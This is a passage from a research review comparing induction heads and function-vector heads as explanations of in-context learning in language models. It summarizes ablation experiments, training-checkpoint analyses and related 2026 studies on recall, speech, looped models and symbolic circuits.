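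The study covered seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama-2-7B, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Of its 45 tasks, 26 were used to identify the function-vector heads and the other 19 to test what happened without them.

Few heads were both induction heads and function-vector heads. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both scores, and in the rest the overlap was 5–15%. Function-vector heads also tended to be in slightly later layers. The two scores are still related. In most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and a typical induction head had a similarly high function-vector score.

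### Ablation with exclusion

When Yin and Steinhardt simply removed the highest-scoring heads of each type, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy most. Removing induction heads hurt it less, but still more than removing random heads. As they removed more heads, the accuracies for the two types converged and the two sets of removed heads overlapped more, so some of the damage from removing induction heads could have come from heads that also carry function vectors.

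To control for this, the researchers used ablation with exclusion. They removed the heads with the highest induction scores but skipped any in the top 2% by function-vector score. They likewise skipped the top 2% by induction score when removing function-vector heads. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, removing 10% by induction score therefore removes about 102 heads and spares the 20 or so strongest function-vector heads.

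In models above a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while leaving the strongest induction heads in place still lowered it substantially. The gap between the effects of the two kinds of head grew with model size, from a similar effect in the 70-million-parameter model. These results used mean ablation, but zero ablation and swapping in another head's output led to the same conclusion.

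The token-loss difference showed the opposite pattern. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected it more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either type had little more effect than removing random heads.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because their score measures a causal effect on few-shot tasks, while the induction score measures only attention on random tokens. The test tasks were separate from those used to choose the heads but of the same general kind, so function-vector heads were more likely from the start to affect the results. The induction score can also miss concept induction heads.

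If a head both matches patterns and encodes the task, sparing it from ablation preserves both abilities. The experiment therefore shows that induction heads without a strong function-vector role are not necessary for these tasks in larger models, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from induction within the heads that have both roles.

### Heads that change their role during training

Yin and Steinhardt also followed both kinds of head through eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Strong induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, and their scores kept rising until the end of training.

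Many of the final function-vector heads began as induction heads. Their induction scores rose early, along with those of heads that remained induction heads, then fell as their function-vector scores grew. The researchers found no head that changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

Perhaps induction helps some heads develop a mechanism that works better, which then replaces it. This would explain why the change goes only one way, but not why some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. The HAPAX models also formed function-vector heads even though they had few strong induction heads to begin with.

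Alternatively, these heads may never stop doing induction. As a head takes on more roles, it attends to more kinds of tokens, so its induction score falls even if it can still match patterns. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores also substantially impairs few-shot learning.

Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, well before strong function-vector heads did. This complicates the argument that function-vector heads drive few-shot learning. Ablating both kinds of head at checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 16,000 could show what the early improvement depends on.

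### Where the results really conflict

Yin and Steinhardt say their conclusion differs from earlier ones because of the measure of in-context learning, the overlap between the two kinds of head, and model size. They consider the measure most important.

The choice of measure explains much of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues, who used the difference in loss between early and late tokens. More recent evidence confirms that this difference is no substitute for few-shot accuracy. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) tracked both measures while training models of up to 3 billion parameters. Few-shot performance improved over training, while the token-loss difference declined because predictions of early tokens improved more than those of late ones. But the choice of measure can't explain the conflict with Crosbie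 and Shutova or with Song and colleagues, because they all tested accuracy on tasks.

Overlap between head types could explain part of that conflict. Neither study controlled for function-vector scores, and the ten or so heads that mattered most in Llama-3-8B may include some that encode the task. The blocking experiment doesn't rule this out, because it stopped the heads from attending to the labels in the examples, and heads that encode the task also depend on attending to those labels. Repeating the ablations on the same tasks and models, but leaving heads with high function-vector scores intact, would show how much the overlap matters.

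Model size can help explain disagreements only with studies of very small models. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter less for few-shot accuracy as models grow to 7 billion parameters. If size explained the other disagreements, removing induction heads should have had very little effect in InternLM2-20B or the two 70B models, but it caused large drops.

The remaining factor, the tasks, seems to account for much of the difference. In Crosbie and Shutova's artificial tasks, the answer is always a label from the prompt, and a label like "Foo" has no meaning apart from the examples. Yin and Steinhardt's tasks include translation and factual questions, where the model has to produce a word that usually isn't in the examples. For these, the model can benefit from identifying the task but gains little from copying a label. Song and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for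 this explanation, because they changed only the labels. The explanation also fits the HAPAX models, which did worse mainly when the answer was in the prompt.

The distinction is not perfect, since some of the 19 test tasks have answers in the prompt, and an average over all the tasks can hide differences between them. No one has combined the two designs. If induction heads matter mainly for arbitrary labels, removing them with exclusion should still hurt performance when symbols replace familiar labels.

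### Recalling lists and reading aloud

Tasks that consist entirely of copying should depend most clearly on induction heads. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) uses two such tasks from research on human memory. It tests models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, before and after instruction tuning.

In one test, eight models each read 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of one word from the middle of the list. Over 5,000 random orders, five of the models gave the highest probability to the word that had originally followed the repeated one. People who recall such lists also tend to name nearby words, including the one before, but the models strongly favoured the next word. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the next word's probability was 0.043 with one induction head removed.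 It fell to 0.014 with 100 removed, but rose to 0.069 when the researchers instead removed 100 random heads with low induction scores. Perhaps some of those heads normally suppress copying.

The Llama models showed almost no preference for the next word in this test. One repeated word after 500 unrelated ones gives little reason to expect more repetition, so even a model that can copy a list might not do so here.

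In the other test, ten lists of 14 letters made the task clear. Each earlier list was followed by an exact copy, and the model had to copy the last one. Mistral and Gemma did not learn this reliably. The table shows how often the other models, having produced one letter of the list, continued with the next:

| Model | Intact | 50 induction heads removed | 50 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
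| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The difference between removing induction heads and removing random heads is less consistent for other numbers of heads. With 25 heads removed, the base Llama model scored slightly lower without random heads (0.46) than without induction heads (0.54). Removing 100 random heads also reduced the instruction-tuned Qwen model's score to zero.

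The way Bajaj and colleagues ranked the heads is another reason for caution. They report an average induction score of 0.34 for the heads of Llama-3.1-8B, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. Crosbie and Shutova found scores of 0.3 or more in just 3% of the heads of Llama-3-8B, a closely related model, so the two scores are evidently not comparable. If most heads score about the same, Bajaj and colleagues' ranking may separate induction heads from others less well.

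Induction heads also seem to matter when the output is speech. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) studied SpiritLM, a version of Llama-2-7B that also reads and produces speech as tokens. After one example of a written sentence with its recording, the model became much better at reading a new sentence aloud. It improved even when the two sentences had no words in common.

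Zero-ablating the 50 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores sharply reduced this ability, while removing 50 random heads had little effect. Of the 50 strongest heads for speech tokens, 25 were not among the 50 strongest for text tokens, and removing only those 25 reduced it about as much as removing all 50.

The test sentence shares no words with the example, so the heads can't be copying its words from the example's recording. But each speech token represents only 25 milliseconds of sound, and the same tokens recur often. Induction heads may therefore help produce speech in general, apart from any role in learning the task. Pouw and colleagues also did not control for function-vector heads.

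### Models that reuse their layers

The balance between the two kinds of head also depends on how a model's depth is built. Kapl and colleagues trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens. An ordinary model had 36 separate layers from the start. They started a depth-grown model with four layers and repeatedly duplicated its middle four until it had 36, and each copy could change afterwards. A looped model had 28 separate layers but applied eight of them twice, for 36 layers of computation.

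Ablation with exclusion confirmed Yin and Steinhardt's main results in all three models (ordinary, grown and looped). Removing function-vector heads hurt performance on 19 few-shot tasks more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads did more damage to the token-loss difference. But removing a larger share of the induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary model on both measures.

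With 9% of heads removed (about 51 of 576), the damage from losing function-vector heads levelled off early in the context, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing through all 4,096 tokens. Late in the context, losing induction heads became more damaging than losing function-vector heads in the grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary one.

In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads that were already strong in the original four layers. Duplication therefore gave the model many induction heads that it did not have to learn separately. That may be why it relies on them more, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the looped model ended with induction scores close to those of the ordinary model.

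With eight examples, the grown model also scored about 7% higher than the ordinary one on GSM8K. Kapl and colleagues did not test whether removing the grown model's additional induction heads eliminates this advantage, so it is unclear whether the heads cause it. They also trained only one model of each kind at this size, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

### Function-vector heads that oppose the right answer

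Removing function-vector heads usually hurts few-shot performance, but this is the combined effect of many heads, some of which work against the correct answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) examined Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt gave four pairs of digits, each labeled A or B, followed by a new pair. The hidden rule might be, for example, that the label is A if the digits add up to more than 7. One family of rules used numerical comparisons like this one, and the other used whether the sum was divisible by a certain number.

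Wang first looked for heads whose contribution to the answer changed when the labels in the examples were shuffled. This test is related to the function-vector score but not identical to it. Wang then changed the rule in the examples while keeping the query the same, and measured how each head's direct contribution affected the answer. Heads that supported the correct label are called writers, and heads that suppressed it are called cancellers. Wang found 54 writers and 27 cancellers across the six combinations of model and rule family, counting a head twice if it had a role in both families.

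On 500 new prompts for each combination, zero-ablating the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, while removing the writers lowered it by 0.6 to 23.4 points. The two effects can mask each other, most clearly in the smallest model. On the comparison rules, removing that model's writers lowered the log probability of the correct label, relative to the wrong one, by 0.25. Removing its cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged, so removing only the whole group would have made these heads appear to have no effect.

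This is a reason to be cautious about any small ablation effect, including the small effect of removing induction heads with exclusion. Some of those heads could help while others hinder, but nobody has tested this. The models were also not very good at the task. Even without its cancellers, the smallest model was right only 61.4% of the time on the comparison rules, where guessing would give about 50%.

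The role of cancellers can change with the task, so they are not simply faulty heads. A group that suppressed the correct label for one family of digit rules also opposed the correct answer on country capitals, but supported the correct answer when the model had to give antonyms.

Wang also found that writer heads put 34–52% of their attention on the labels in the examples. This makes it more likely that blocking attention to labels, as Crosbie and Shutova did, also interferes with heads that encode the task.

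### A function vector inside a symbolic circuit

A function vector encodes the task, but other heads still have to carry it out. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) studies this in a task where the answer is always a copy of an earlier token. Each example consists of three arbitrary tokens that follow the pattern ABA or ABB, and the model has to complete a new pair. After "lamp river", the answer is "lamp" under ABA and "river" under ABB.

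Yang and colleagues had earlier described a three-stage circuit for such patterns. Abstraction heads convert the tokens into variables, roughly "first item" and "second item". Symbolic induction heads then continue the pattern of variables, much as ordinary induction heads continue a pattern of tokens. Finally, retrieval heads find the token that the predicted variable stands for. Yang and colleagues also found that a head's importance for symbolic induction correlated at 0.82 with its importance for function vectors.

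In Google's Gemma 2-2B, accuracy on the ABA pattern rises from 17% with one example to 99% with ten. Mostly the same heads matter throughout, but their contributions grow, in one case eightfold. When Wessel copied the outputs of 16 induction and retrieval heads from a ten-example prompt into a prompt without examples, accuracy on ABA rose from 1% to 56%. Copying only the retrieval heads' outputs gave 18%, so most of the improvement did not come from inserting the answer.

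Wessel then built a function vector for each pattern from the average outputs of 29 heads and added it, multiplied by 25, to the residual stream of prompts without examples:

| Prompt without examples | Accuracy on ABA | Accuracy on ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No function vector | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector added | 86% | 89% |
| Added, with the symbolic induction heads removed | 65% | 89% |
| Added, with the retrieval heads removed | 13% | 29% |

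A random vector of the same length gave only 0.5% on ABA, so a large disturbance alone does not explain the improvement. The function vector can replace the symbolic induction heads completely for ABB and mostly for ABA, but the retrieval heads must still turn the pattern into a token.

In this task, induction and function vectors are compatible explanations. The function vector plays much the same role as the output of heads that perform induction on variables, and a later stage does the copying. However, a test with repeated random tokens might not find these symbolic induction heads, so an experiment that chooses which heads to remove by their ordinary induction score could leave this circuit largely intact.

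The result may not apply to other kinds of few-shot learning. When a model translates a word or names a country's capital, the prompt usually doesn't contain the answer for a retrieval head to copy, so a function vector for such a task must act at least partly through other components.
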